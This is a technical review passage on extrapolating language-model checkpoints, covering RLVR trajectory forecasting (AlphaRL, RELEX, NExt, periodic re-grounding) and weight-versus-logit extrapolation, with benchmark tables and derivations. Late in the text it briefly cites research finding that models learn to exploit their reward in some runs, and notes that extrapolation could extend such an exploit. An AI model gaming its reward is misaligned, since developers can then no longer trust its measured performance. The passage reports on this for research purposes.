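Zhang and colleagues found related failures when they read ThinkLogit's wrong answers. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and the solver must find which starting sizes lose. The steered model correctly found that 21 is a winning position, then listed it among the losing ones. That error hid the simple pattern in the other numbers, and the model went on checking sizes one at a time until it ran out of space. Another problem required a geometric insight that the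 model missed, and it repeated the same derivation for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing. The small model's logit difference kept steering it to continue, even after more reasoning had stopped helping. Zhang and colleagues propose lowering λ when the text starts to repeat.

They also tried correcting the logit difference itself. They collected maths problems that only one of the two models had solved and trained the 1.5B reasoning model with DPO to prefer the correct solution. This raised the steered 32B model's average maths accuracy by a further 3.7 per cent in relative terms. Both kinds of problem were necessary. Training only on problems that the large model had solved and the small one had not reduced accuracy on AMC 2023 to 51.9 per cent, below the 57.2 per cent that the 32B model scored without steering. The correction was also specific to maths, and the steered model's programming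 score fell from 54.1 to 52.4 per cent.

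## Predicting later reinforcement learning checkpoints from early ones

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can take hundreds or thousands of steps, and each step is slow because the model must write many long solutions before it can learn from them. If the weights moved in a straight line at a constant speed, developers could calculate every later checkpoint from two early ones and skip most of the training.

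The formula is the same as for a finished model. With checkpoints at steps t₀ and t₁ and a target step T:

θ_T = θ_t₀ + λ(θ_t₁ − θ_t₀), where λ = (T − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)

ExPO uses the extrapolation coefficient only as a setting to search over. In forecasting a later checkpoint, the coefficient also corresponds to an amount of training, so researchers can check the forecast by training the model for that amount and comparing it with the resulting checkpoint.

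### How straight the path is

Wang and colleagues took public checkpoints from the 1.5B model DeepScaleR and, for each weight that changed during training, fitted a straight line to its value against the training step. They then calculated R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. More than 70 per cent of the weights had an R² above 0.7, and most values were near 0.8.

They tested the model's outputs in a similar way. The starting model wrote 64 solutions to each question in a set from AIME 2024, and every later checkpoint assigned a log-probability to each token of those solutions. Because the text was fixed, any differences in log-probability came from changes in the model, not in the sampled text. The log-probabilities changed about as linearly as the weights. "Wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while most tokens inside calculations barely changed in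 probability.

The pattern held across twelve RLVR runs, which covered models from 1.5B to 32B parameters, three reinforcement learning algorithms, and both reasoning and instruction-following data. The median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 for weights and from 0.73 to 0.84 for tokens. For an SFT run, the medians were 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for tokens.

A line fitted to a random walk with no drift has an average R² of about 0.44, so the SFT weights moved about as steadily as a random walk would, while the RLVR weights had a real drift. But a high R² doesn't guarantee a good forecast. A line fitted to a quantity that grows with the square root of the number of steps has an R² of 0.96, yet a line drawn from the quantity's start through the point a third of the way along overshoots the end by 73 per cent. Wang and colleagues also fitted each line to the whole run, which a forecaster can't do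 because the later checkpoints don't exist yet.

### Why noisy rewards might straighten the path

Most of these runs used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same score, so a correct step is penalised if the solution later goes wrong, and a mistake is rewarded if the model later fixes it.

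Wang and colleagues argue that this noise is the main reason for the straight path. Over many steps, the undeserved rewards and penalties mostly cancel out. The signal is too noisy for the model to learn rare patterns, so training steadily pushes it towards the patterns that appear most often in successful answers.

They support this with a theorem about a simplified version of GRPO. It assumes that the weights stay close enough to their starting point for the gradients of the model's log-probabilities to change very little. The average update is then close to:

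√(p/(1 − p)) · v

where p is the model's success rate and v is the average gradient of the log-probability of successful answers, measured at the start of training. The direction v is fixed, so the path is nearly straight. The speed can still change, since the factor in front rises from 0.5 to 2 as the success rate goes from 20 to 80 per cent. The derivation concerns the average update, in which the noise has already cancelled, so it explains a steady direction without showing that noise causes it.

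The experiments address the cause more directly. Wang and colleagues first tested three other explanations:

- **Small changes.** A network is nearly linear over short distances, so tiny updates might explain the result. But weights that changed by more than 5 per cent also had an average R² above 0.7, and so did the weights in a run with ten times the usual learning rate.
- **The optimiser.** AdamW, the usual optimiser, averages recent gradients and might smooth the path. Plain gradient descent without this averaging gave a median R² of 0.81.
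- **Earlier SFT.** Supervised training might have left the model in an unusually flat region. RLVR applied directly to a base model gave a median of 0.87.

They then added noise to SFT, because removing it from RLVR would have required far too many sampled solutions. In one version, they reversed the sign of the loss for randomly chosen tokens, which trained the model to make those tokens less likely. In the other, they cut each example at a random point and chose one sign for everything before the cut. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58 in the first version and 0.57 in the second, but fell again when they added more noise.

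Noise can straighten a path, but in this test it closed less than half of the gap in straightness between SFT and RLVR. The SFT run also had a learning rate a thousand times higher than most of the RLVR runs, which may explain some of the difference.

On-policy distillation suggests that something besides the noise contributes. The student trains on text it writes itself and gets a far more detailed signal than a single reward for the final answer, yet *Learning to Foresee* (2026) reports that this training also settles on a few directions early and then mostly moves further along them. RLVR also trains a model on its own text, while SFT uses text from elsewhere. That difference might matter as much as the noise, though nobody seems to have separated the two effects.

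### Extending the line from two checkpoints

Wang and colleagues built forecasts from pairs of DeepScaleR checkpoints and tested them on AIME 2024. As the target step increased, accuracy rose and then fell. With checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy peaked near step 900 (λ = 3).

They attribute the fall to errors in the slope. The change over the first 300 steps contains both the steady drift and noise that has not cancelled out, and extrapolating to step 900 triples both. The benefit of more drift shrinks as the model nears its best performance, while the damage from noise keeps growing.

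They advise taking the first checkpoint from 20 to 30 per cent of the way through the available training, after the unstable early phase, and using the latest checkpoint as the second. The best λ varied by task, so they recommend tuning it on a validation set. Tuning takes little compute compared with training, but the need for it means that users can't determine from the forecast alone when to stop.

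### Periodic re-grounding

A forecast becomes inaccurate when it relies on an old slope for too long. Periodic re-grounding limits this error by remeasuring the slope at regular intervals. The developers train normally for m steps, then calculate the average change per step and add it n times without any training. They then resume training from the resulting model and repeat the cycle.

The most aggressive schedule that Wang and colleagues report alternated 20 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones. It passed 38 per cent accuracy on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, whereas ordinary training took 1,100, which gives the paper's headline speed-up of 6.1 times. The 180 real steps made up nine cycles, or 1,080 steps including the extrapolated ones, so up to this accuracy an extrapolated step helped about as much as a real one.

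The speed-up was much smaller at the slightly higher target of 40 per cent. A schedule of 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps needed 900 real steps to reach it, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. Each extrapolated step therefore replaced a little over half a real one. Anyone who wants the best possible model should expect a speed-up closer to 1.6 times.

Re-grounding also helped with the same amount of real training. After 1,200 real steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 41.2 per cent with re-grounding and 38.3 per cent without. Re-grounding raised the average over three maths tests and one programming test from 45.9 to 46.8 per cent, although the programming score fell by about a point.

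Raising the learning rate is simpler but did not give the same benefit. Wang and colleagues found that the gradient at a single step had a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of training, so multiplying each step by ten mostly multiplies noise. Doing so lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 42 to 32 per cent. Re-grounding averages the noise over 20 or more steps before taking a long step.

*RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) uses the extrapolated model as a teacher instead of continuing training from it. Each round trains a model with RLVR, extrapolates from an earlier checkpoint through the new one, and then trains the new model towards the extrapolated model's next-token probabilities. This did better than RLVR alone on maths, science, programming and multi-step agent tasks, but took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long. Li, Yavuz and Joty argue that the training path doesn't need to be perfectly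 straight for the extrapolated model to work as a teacher. In their runs, three directions accounted for about 87 per cent of the variance, which limits how far an extrapolation can stray.

### AlphaRL and the dominant direction

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced the earliest of these forecasting methods, AlphaRL, in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They based it on a finding about fully trained models. They used a singular value decomposition to find the largest rank-one component of the change that reinforcement learning had made to each weight matrix. They then scaled this component up to the size of the full change and added only this component to the base model. The result kept 99 per cent of the fully trained model's accuracy on average. Models trained by SFT or ordinary distillation needed many more components.

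The 99 per cent is a share of the final accuracy, which includes what the base model could already do. Whenever that share is below 100 per cent, the share of the improvement over the base model that is retained must be even lower.

AlphaRL finds the largest component at each of several early checkpoints and fits a linear relationship between these components and accuracy on MATH-500. It then works backwards from a target accuracy, rather than a training step, to the component that should produce it. Cai and colleagues define accuracy relative to the fully trained model and set the target to 1, so a developer in the middle of a run would have to guess the final accuracy.

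The table gives average accuracy on six tests for an 8B Qwen3 base model, trained with three different algorithms.

| Algorithm | After 40% of training (%) | With AlphaRL (%) | Full training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

Cai and colleagues describe this as a speed-up of up to 2.5 times that keeps more than 96 per cent of the final performance. But the partly trained models already had between 87 and 91 per cent of that performance, so a better measure is the share of the remaining improvement that AlphaRL supplied. It supplied nearly all of it for DAPO, about two thirds for GRPO and about half for RLOO. When predicting from 10 per cent of training, it supplied between a third and a half.

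### RELEX step by step

RELEX uses every checkpoint in an early window, and the only fitting it needs is a straight line. Wei, Zhu and colleagues, in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, apply it separately to each tensor, meaning each block of weights such as one attention matrix:

1. Subtract the starting weights from the weights at each observed step, and write each change as one long row of numbers.
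2. Stack the rows into a table with one row per step, and use a singular value decomposition to find v, the single direction that best fits all the rows.
3. Measure how far each change extends along v. This gives one number per step, c_t.
4. Fit a straight line, c_t = at + b, by least squares.
5. Extend the line to the target step T and predict the weights as θ₀ + (aT + b)v.

For example, suppose a tensor has only two weights, which have changed by (3.7, 3.4) at step 25, (8.3, 5.6) at step 50 and (12.0, 9.0) at step 75, in some small unit. The best single direction is very close to (0.8, 0.6), and the changes extend 5, 10 and 15 units along it. A line fitted to these distances reaches 100 at step 500, so the predicted change is (80, 60). The first two changes deviate slightly from this direction, on opposite sides. RELEX discards these deviations as noise, so the extrapolation doesn't multiply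 them.

AlphaRL and RELEX both use "rank-1" approximations, but of different things. AlphaRL approximates the change in a weight matrix at one checkpoint, reducing almost 17 million numbers to about 8,000 for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. RELEX keeps a value for all 17 million and approximates their changes over training as movement in one direction, so that they all grow in fixed proportion to one another. For most tensors, the distance along this direction had an R² above 0.98 against the training step, much higher than for individual weights.

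Wei and colleagues trained three models on MATH problems for 500 steps with GRPO, then tried to predict the last checkpoint from the first 75 or 100 steps. The average in the table covers MATH and five harder competition tests.

| Model | Steps used | MATH before training (%) | MATH, full training (%) | MATH, RELEX (%) | Average, full training (%) | Average, RELEX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
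| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 75 | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 75 | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 100 | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 47.1 | 46.2 |

Matching a full run with 15 to 20 per cent of the training is a strong result. The apparent gains over full training are less convincing because several of the competition tests are small. On one of them, the smallest model improved from 0.4 to 2.1 per cent, a difference of only a few answers.

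RELEX also scored higher on MATH than Wang and colleagues' two-checkpoint method, by 1.2, 2.8 and 0.2 points on the three models. Part of that lead may come from the choice of window. Wei and colleagues tried windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps, and for the two smaller models, the window in the table gave the best MATH score at step 500. The other windows gave scores up to about two points lower.

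### What RELEX gains from its simplicity

Wei and colleagues varied each part of the method on the smallest model, using the first 75 steps. These are the MATH scores for the predicted checkpoint at step 500:

| Version | MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| One direction, straight line (RELEX) | 71.6 |
| Raw weights, straight line | 70.7 |
| Five directions, straight line | 70.6 |
| Ten directions, straight line | 70.5 |
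| One direction, neural network | 72.1 |
| One direction, cubic polynomial | 0.1 |

Adding directions beyond the first slightly lowered accuracy at every target step. In one typical tensor, the first direction accounted for 81 per cent of the variance among the top five and grew smoothly. The other four moved erratically, so a line fitted to their movement would mostly extend noise.

The cubic polynomial failed because it could fit small fluctuations in the window. Going from step 75 to step 500 multiplies the step number by 6.7 but a cubic term by almost 300. The neural network did about as well as the straight line, slightly better at some steps and worse at others, and took more work to fit.

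### How far RELEX reaches

The paper's abstract says that RELEX can predict checkpoints 10 to 20 times beyond the observed window with continued improvement. The detailed MATH results support the lower end of that range better than the upper end:

| Model | Steps used | Step 500 (%) | Step 750 (%) | Step 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
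| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

With 50 steps of training, forecasts at ten times the window gave a good model in all three cases. At twenty times, all three models scored lower than at ten, and the 8B model was far worse than before any training. A longer window made the distant forecasts much better for two models but much worse for the 4B model. Wei and colleagues suggest that the main direction is less stable in some models than in others, and recommend testing the window for each model.

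They also compared the predicted weights with the real ones, again for the smallest model and a 75-step window. By step 500, the predicted change was 2.7 times as long as the real one, and their cosine similarity was only 0.35 (1 would mean the same direction). RELEX therefore matched the final checkpoint's accuracy without correctly predicting its weights.

Multiplying the two figures suggests that the prediction moved about 0.35 × 2.7 = 0.95 times the right distance along the direction of the real change. It also moved about two and a half times the right distance at right angles to that change, apparently without harming the model's maths. This calculation is rough because both figures are averages over many tensors. If it is right, the forecast works because large errors in most directions do the model little harm, and the collapses at step 1,000 may be where the errors became too large.

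### Disagreement about linearity

In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) dispute that the path is straight enough to extrapolate. They fitted lines to the largest rank-one component of each matrix's change over the first 10 checkpoints of a run, then tested the lines on the next 5. For more than half of the parameters, R² was below zero, meaning that the line fit the later values worse than their average did.

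This contradicts the other papers less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues calculated R² on the same checkpoints they used to fit their lines. Chen and colleagues used later checkpoints, which is the fairer test of a forecast but also a harsh one, because a weight may drift so little over five checkpoints that a small error in the line's height makes R² negative. They also tracked the same kind of component as AlphaRL, recalculated at every checkpoint, so its direction can rotate during training. RELEX avoids this by fixing one direction for the whole window.

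Their alternative, NExt, trains a small neural network to predict how the components will change. It runs RLVR for 150 steps using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, then extrapolates and trains for another 100 steps. The table compares NExt with ordinary GRPO and two linear methods, one from Cai and colleagues and one from Wang and colleagues. The figures are average maths accuracy over five tests for the two larger models and two tests for the smaller ones.

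| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO, 250 steps (%) | Linear methods, 250 steps (%) | NExt, 250 steps (%) | GRPO, 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.9 | 18.7 and 19.7 | 21.6 | 21.1 |
| 3B | 29.5 | 28.4 and 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.7 |
| 7B | 23.1 | 21.6 and 22.7 | 24.2 | 24.0 |
| 14B | 26.3 | 25.0 and 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.7 |

NExt matched 400 steps of GRPO with 250, a reduction of 37.5 per cent. In the same test, linear methods were mostly no better than ordinary training for the same number of steps. Wei and colleagues, however, found that neural predictors had no consistent advantage over a line, though they didn't test NExt. Until someone runs RELEX and NExt on the same training run, it is hard to say whether the path's shape or the details of each method explain the difference.

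An early window may not show the final direction. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared the main directions of change at each checkpoint with those at the end of training. RLVR narrowed towards a few directions but settled on the final ones later than on-policy distillation did. This would explain why AlphaRL recovered much more from 40 per cent of a run than from 10 per cent.

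A forecast can also omit parts of the full change. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, kept only the largest rank-one component of each matrix's change in five reasoning models, and most scores on tasks other than maths fell. For a 32B Qwen2.5 model, instruction-following dropped from 53.4 to 46.7 per cent and a safety test from 86.6 to 82.2 per cent. These results apply directly to AlphaRL and less clearly to RELEX, which keeps a different kind of direction. But RELEX was tested only on maths, so its tests couldn't have detected such losses.

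### Forecasting a run and going past a finished model

Developers can check a forecast of an unfinished run by continuing training and comparing the results. They also have good reason to expect further training to help, because they stopped to save money while the reward was still rising. ExPO usually extrapolates past the point where the KL penalty held training back, and there is no later checkpoint to compare the result with. ExPO's best result is closer to a forecast, because it came from a DPO run stopped after a fifth of its steps.

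A forecast becomes the other kind of extrapolation when its target lies beyond the point where training would have levelled off. GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same question, so a question that the model always answers correctly stops contributing to the drift. Real training can therefore slow down, while a straight-line forecast continues at the same speed. The RELEX runs had levelled off by step 500, so predicting step 1,000 no longer saved any useful training. Cai and colleagues found a similar limit in finished models. When they varied the size of the dominant component, accuracy peaked at about 0.7 times the length of the full change.

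Wang and colleagues found that weights stopped moving linearly near entropy collapse, when a model becomes so sure of its choices that it stops exploring. Extrapolating the logits from before that point gave better scores than continuing to train. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the main direction of change also drifts more in runs where the model learns to exploit its reward than in clean runs. A model extrapolated from early checkpoints might therefore miss a problem that develops late, so it would predict the real run poorly but could be a better model. If the exploit had already begun in those checkpoints, extrapolation would extend it.

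Extrapolation between finished models can also produce a model that no amount of further training would. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng and colleagues extended the line through two sibling models trained to write code under different rewards. Past one of the two models, programs ran out of time or memory less often but gave wrong answers more often, while the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat over a wide range. Neither model's training was moving toward this balance of errors, so the result isn't a forecast of later training, and a developer can judge it only by whether the new balance is useful.

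## Where weight and logit extrapolation agree and where they part

Weight and logit extrapolation start from the same two checkpoints and produce the same model at λ = 0 and λ = 1. They differ at other values of λ because a network's logits don't change in proportion to its weights. A short calculation gives the gap's approximate size, which grows quickly above λ = 1.

### How fast the two methods separate

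Fix the text that the model reads, and move its weights along the line through the two checkpoints. Expanding the logits to second order gives:

z(θ₀ + λΔθ) ≈ z₀ + λu + λ²q

Here u is the first-order change in the logits at λ = 1 and q is the second-order part. Each holds one number per token. Setting λ = 1 gives the tuned model's logits, so the logit difference is:

Δz = u + q

Logit extrapolation multiplies this whole difference by λ. Weight extrapolation multiplies u by λ but q by λ². Subtracting the logit result from the weight result leaves:

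(λ² − λ)q = λ(λ − 1)q

For example, suppose training moves a weight from 1 to 1.1, and changes in earlier layers move its input from 2 to 2.1. The output, which is their product, rises from 2 to 2.31. Of that increase, 0.30 is first-order and the remaining 0.01 is q. The table compares extrapolating the weight and its input with extrapolating the output directly.

| λ | Gap as a multiple of q | Weight and input extrapolated | Output extrapolated |
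|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 2.1525 | 2.1550 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.3100 | 2.3100 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.4725 | 2.4650 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.9900 | 2.9300 |
| 9 | 72 | 5.5100 | 4.7900 |

Between the checkpoints, the gap never exceeds a quarter of q. It stays below that up to about λ = 1.2, so a small extrapolation is no riskier in this respect than interpolation. At λ = 1.5, the value that suited most of the public models in the ExPO experiments, the gap is three times its maximum between the checkpoints. Agreement between weight and logit mixing during interpolation is therefore weak evidence that they agree at λ = 3.

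The gap also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves that averaging several models' weights gives the same outputs as averaging their predictions, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the distance between the models. Similarly, halving Δθ cuts q to a quarter. But a shorter training run needs a larger λ to reach the same weights, and the larger λ widens the gap by more than the smaller Δθ narrows it. For example, going to λ = 1.5 from a full run gives a gap of 0.75q, while reaching the same point from halfway along the line takes λ = 3 and gives a gap of 6 × q/4, or 1.5q.

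Developers can estimate q before they extrapolate. They average the two checkpoints' logits, subtract the logits of the model with the checkpoints' averaged weights, and multiply the difference by four.

### Why a gap doesn't show which method is better

The calculation ignores third-order and higher terms, which matter more as λ grows. A third-order term c would add λ(λ² − 1)c to the gap, which is about 1.9c at λ = 1.5 and 720c at λ = 9. The figure of 72q at λ = 9 therefore suggests that the methods may differ a lot, but it is a poor estimate of how much. The calculation also assumes that both methods are applied to the same context. Once they produce different tokens, their contexts differ and their outputs may diverge further.

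Logit extrapolation follows a straight line in logit space by construction, and weight extrapolation curves away from it. The straight line isn't necessarily the right path, because DeRa's formula only approximates a retrained model when applied token by token, and it can promote rare tokens whose logits there is no reason to trust. When forecasting an RLVR run, weight extrapolation reaches the later checkpoint if the weights move at a constant speed, and logit extrapolation misses it by λ(λ − 1)q. If the logits move at a constant speed instead, logit extrapolation reaches the checkpoint and weight extrapolation misses it by the same amount.

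Wortsman and colleagues took the comparison a step further in *Model soups* by asking which kind of mixture has the lower loss. With their calibration factor set to 1 and λ in place of their α, the result is:

loss with mixed weights − loss with mixed logits ≈ ½λ(1 − λ)(V − C)

C measures how sharply the loss curves upward along the line between the models. V is the variance of the logit difference across the answers to which the mixed model gives high probability. It is small when the two models nearly agree or when the mixed model puts most of its probability on one answer. Between the endpoints, upward curvature favours mixing weights and a large V favours mixing logits.

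Above λ = 1, the factor (1 − λ) becomes negative, so both preferences reverse. A loss that curves upward then favours logit extrapolation, unless V is larger than the curvature. This reversal follows from the same algebra, but Wortsman and colleagues derived and tested the formula only for interpolation. They tested it on image classifiers and didn't expect the approximation to be tight for models trained at the highest learning rate, which had moved far from their starting point.

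Even between the endpoints, neither method was more accurate on every test. In the main CLIP experiment, combining logits gave 81.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.0 per cent for combining weights. On shifted test sets, combining weights gave 50.8 per cent, compared with 49.4 per cent for combining logits. Each score comes from a mixture of several models, built by adding models one at a time and keeping those that helped.

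### Why the second-order term stayed small in RLVR

Researchers have looked at this term most directly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Steps are Informative*, an earlier version of the paper on linear RLVR training, asked why a transformer's outputs should change linearly when its computation is far from linear. They began with one linear layer, y = Wx. Suppose its weights change by W′ at each step t and its input changes by x′. Then:

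y = W⁰x⁰ + (W′x⁰ + W⁰x′)t + W′x′t²

The last term is second-order, the product of two small changes. For example, if the weights and the input both grow by 1 per cent over training, the first-order terms add 2 per cent to the output and the second-order term adds only 0.01 per cent. Wang and colleagues measured these contributions in a representative layer and found that the first-order terms dominated, while the second-order term was small in every sample. Most of the change in the layer's output came from the change in its input, which accumulates the changes from earlier layers.

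They add that the second-order term usually has no effect, because the model stores numbers in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits, so rounding removes a change of 0.01 per cent.

Extrapolation weakens the rounding argument because, at λ = 9, the first-order terms in the example reach 18 per cent and the product reaches 0.81 per cent, which is large enough to survive rounding. The product is still small compared with the first-order change, so the two methods would nearly agree in this one layer. But a whole model has dozens of layers, with nonlinear attention and activation functions, and small differences could add up. Wang and colleagues expect roughly the same analysis to hold for attention and embedding layers.

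Their later version provides some evidence for the whole network. Internal activations followed a nearly straight line against the training step in every layer except the first, and so did the logits, with an R² close to 1. This makes close agreement between the methods plausible over the distance that training covered. A large gap is still possible further along the line, where there are no real checkpoints to measure.

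### Direct comparisons

Liu and colleagues made the only direct comparison on a preference-tuned chat model. In their MT-Bench test of DeRa, which mixes logits, on Zephyr-7b, they also tried mixing the two checkpoints' weights at the same values of λ, from 0 to 2. Mixing weights worked, but the answers scored lower than DeRa's. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work on combining weights had also found a drop in performance.

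The test covers only one model and one judge. Zephyr also had little to gain above λ = 1 with either method. ExPO's search on the same model chose λ = 1.1, the smallest extrapolation among its twelve public models. By the formula above, the gap between the methods is at most 0.25q below λ = 1 and reaches 2q at λ = 2, so any difference in quality should be easiest to see near the top of the range.

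RLVR gives the opposite result. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* compares RELEX with the simpler methods from Wang and colleagues, which extend a line through two checkpoints in the weights or in the logits. Each method predicts step 500 of a run from the first 75 or 100 steps, and scores are averaged over MATH and five competition tests.

| Model | MATH, logits (%) | MATH, weights (%) | MATH, full training (%) | Average, logits (%) | Average, weights (%) | Average, full training (%) |
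|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64.9 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 25.0 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 79.2 | 82.8 | 85.5 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 81.8 | 87.2 | 88.5 | 40.7 | 43.7 | 47.1 |

Weight extrapolation beat logit extrapolation on MATH by 3.6 to 5.5 points. ExPO, which also extrapolates weights but with a fixed coefficient, beat logit extrapolation on all three models too. On the competition tests, logit extrapolation led in five of 15 comparisons and tied in one, but each lead was less than a point.

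The two methods could get similar scores and still produce different models. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) mixed pairs of image classifiers that had started from different random weights. Close to either endpoint, mixing weights and mixing logits gave similar accuracy but substantially different logits. To a first approximation, mixing in a little of the second model's weights multiplied all the first model's logits by a constant. This scaling doesn't change which class has the highest logit, so it doesn't affect accuracy. In a language model, it would act like a change of temperature, making the sampled text more or less varied.

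### Why logit extrapolation succeeds in one paper and fails in another

In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, logit extrapolation averaged 46.7 per cent accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 44.8 per cent for standard reinforcement learning, a relative gain of 4.2 per cent. This seems to conflict with the table above, where the same method falls well short of full training. Several differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy.

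The most important difference is probably the baseline. Wang and colleagues extrapolated past the range where their training was stable and compared the result with continued training. They suggest that logit extrapolation keeps the useful direction from earlier steps and avoids the entropy collapse or overfitting that can occur late in a run. The runs in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* lasted until accuracy levelled off at 500 steps, so the extrapolated model had to match a healthy checkpoint. When continued training makes a model worse, stopping early may also help, and comparing the extrapolated model with the best checkpoint before the decline would show how much extrapolation adds.

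The two papers also differ in their use of a KL penalty during training. Wang and colleagues used none, whereas Wei and colleagues used a small one, with a coefficient of 0.001. The penalty might have helped keep Wei and colleagues' runs stable, although neither paper isolates its effect.

The distance extrapolated also matters. With the base model as the first checkpoint, predicting step 500 requires λ = 6.7 from step 75 and λ = 5 from step 100. The gap between weight and logit extrapolation is then about 38q and 20q respectively, so there is no reason to expect similar results. A later first checkpoint would make λ larger. Wang and colleagues don't report the checkpoints or the λ behind their 4.2 per cent gain. If they extrapolated only a short way past a late checkpoint, their result would be compatible with the poor results at λ = 5 or more.

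The models also differed in how much they had left to learn. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues extrapolated from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already reason at length. Wei and colleagues started from base models that improved very quickly. For the smallest, MATH accuracy was 48.2 per cent before training. RELEX's forecast for step 100 was already at 67.8 per cent, and full training reached only 71.5 per cent. Most of the improvement had happened by the end of the observation window, so multiplying the early change by nearly seven could easily overshoot.

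Logit extrapolation appears to have overshot. With the smallest model it scored 64.9 per cent, below RELEX's step-100 forecast from the same observed steps. With the 4B model it scored 79.2 per cent, against 79.6 for the step-100 forecast. Extrapolating the logits to step 500 was probably no better than stopping near the end of the window, and a smaller λ might have worked better.

This doesn't explain why weight extrapolation still worked at the same λ. One possible reason is that a transformer normalises its internal activations just before it computes the logits. Large weight changes can alter the direction of those activations, but their size stays roughly fixed, which limits how large the logits can become. Logit extrapolation has no such limit. At λ = 6.7, a token that training made twice as likely gains a factor of about 100 over a token whose probability didn't change. RELEX's forecasts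 also stayed accurate on maths despite large errors in the predicted weights, so the network seems to tolerate many of the errors that weight extrapolation makes. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Decoding settings may account for some of the difference. Wang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95 per cent of the probability. This excludes a stray token if its probability stays low after extrapolation. Wei and colleagues gave the smallest model about 4,000 tokens for each MATH answer and always chose the most likely token. If extrapolation made that model's answers longer, the limit would have cut some of them off. But Wei and colleagues used the same settings for both kinds of extrapolation, so the settings alone can't explain why weight extrapolation did better.

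The results on Zephyr and on RLVR still conflict, and the experiments differ in training method, λ and test. A better experiment would apply both methods to one pair of checkpoints at values of λ from 1.1 to 10, measuring q at each value. It would show whether logit extrapolation is better close to the tuned checkpoint and weight extrapolation is better further out, as the current results suggest.

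### What each method requires

Practical limits often determine the choice between weight and logit extrapolation before quality becomes a factor. The table also includes transferring a small model's logit difference to a larger model, which has its own requirements.

| | Weight extrapolation | Logit extrapolation | Logit transfer to a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models run for each token | 1 | 2 | 3 |
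| Memory when generating | One model | Two models and two caches | One large model, two small ones and three caches |
| Access needed | All weights of both checkpoints | Logits from both checkpoints | Logits from all three models |
| What must match | Architecture, and in practice a shared starting point | Vocabulary | Vocabulary, unless a conversion step is added |
| Result | A standalone model | A decoding procedure | A decoding procedure |
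| Changing λ | Build another model | Change one number | Change one number |

A 7B model takes about 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, so running two takes about 28 gigabytes, not counting their caches. In their Zephyr demonstration, Liu and colleagues compressed both checkpoints to 4 bits per weight, reducing the total to about 7 gigabytes.

Developers can compress, fine-tune or publish a weight-extrapolated model like any other checkpoint. Logit extrapolation produces a standalone model only if someone trains a student to match the combined logits, which uses some of the training compute that extrapolation saves.

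Logit extrapolation is more convenient when λ has to vary, as when a researcher tries 20 settings or a service adjusts λ for each request. A server can answer two users at different values of λ in the same batch, because λ enters only when the program adds the logits together. Weight extrapolation needs a separate copy of the model for each value, but a company that wants one fixed setting for millions of users would normally prefer it.

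Two networks need more than the same architecture for their weights to be mixed usefully. If they were trained separately, they can keep similar features in different neurons, so adding their weights combines unrelated features. Kiss and colleagues reordered the neurons of one classifier to match the other before mixing. In networks 16 times the standard width, mixing in 10 per cent of the other model then raised accuracy by 0.18 points on average, whereas doing so without the reordering lowered it by 0.07 points. Successive checkpoints from one training run don't have this problem because they share a starting point. Logit mixing avoids it because each logit refers to the same token in both models.

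Both methods need the earlier checkpoint, so neither helps when a developer has released only the final model. Logit extrapolation needs only the logits, but commercial interfaces that offer them usually return them for only a few of the most likely tokens. The difference between the two models' logits can't be calculated for a token missing from either model's results.

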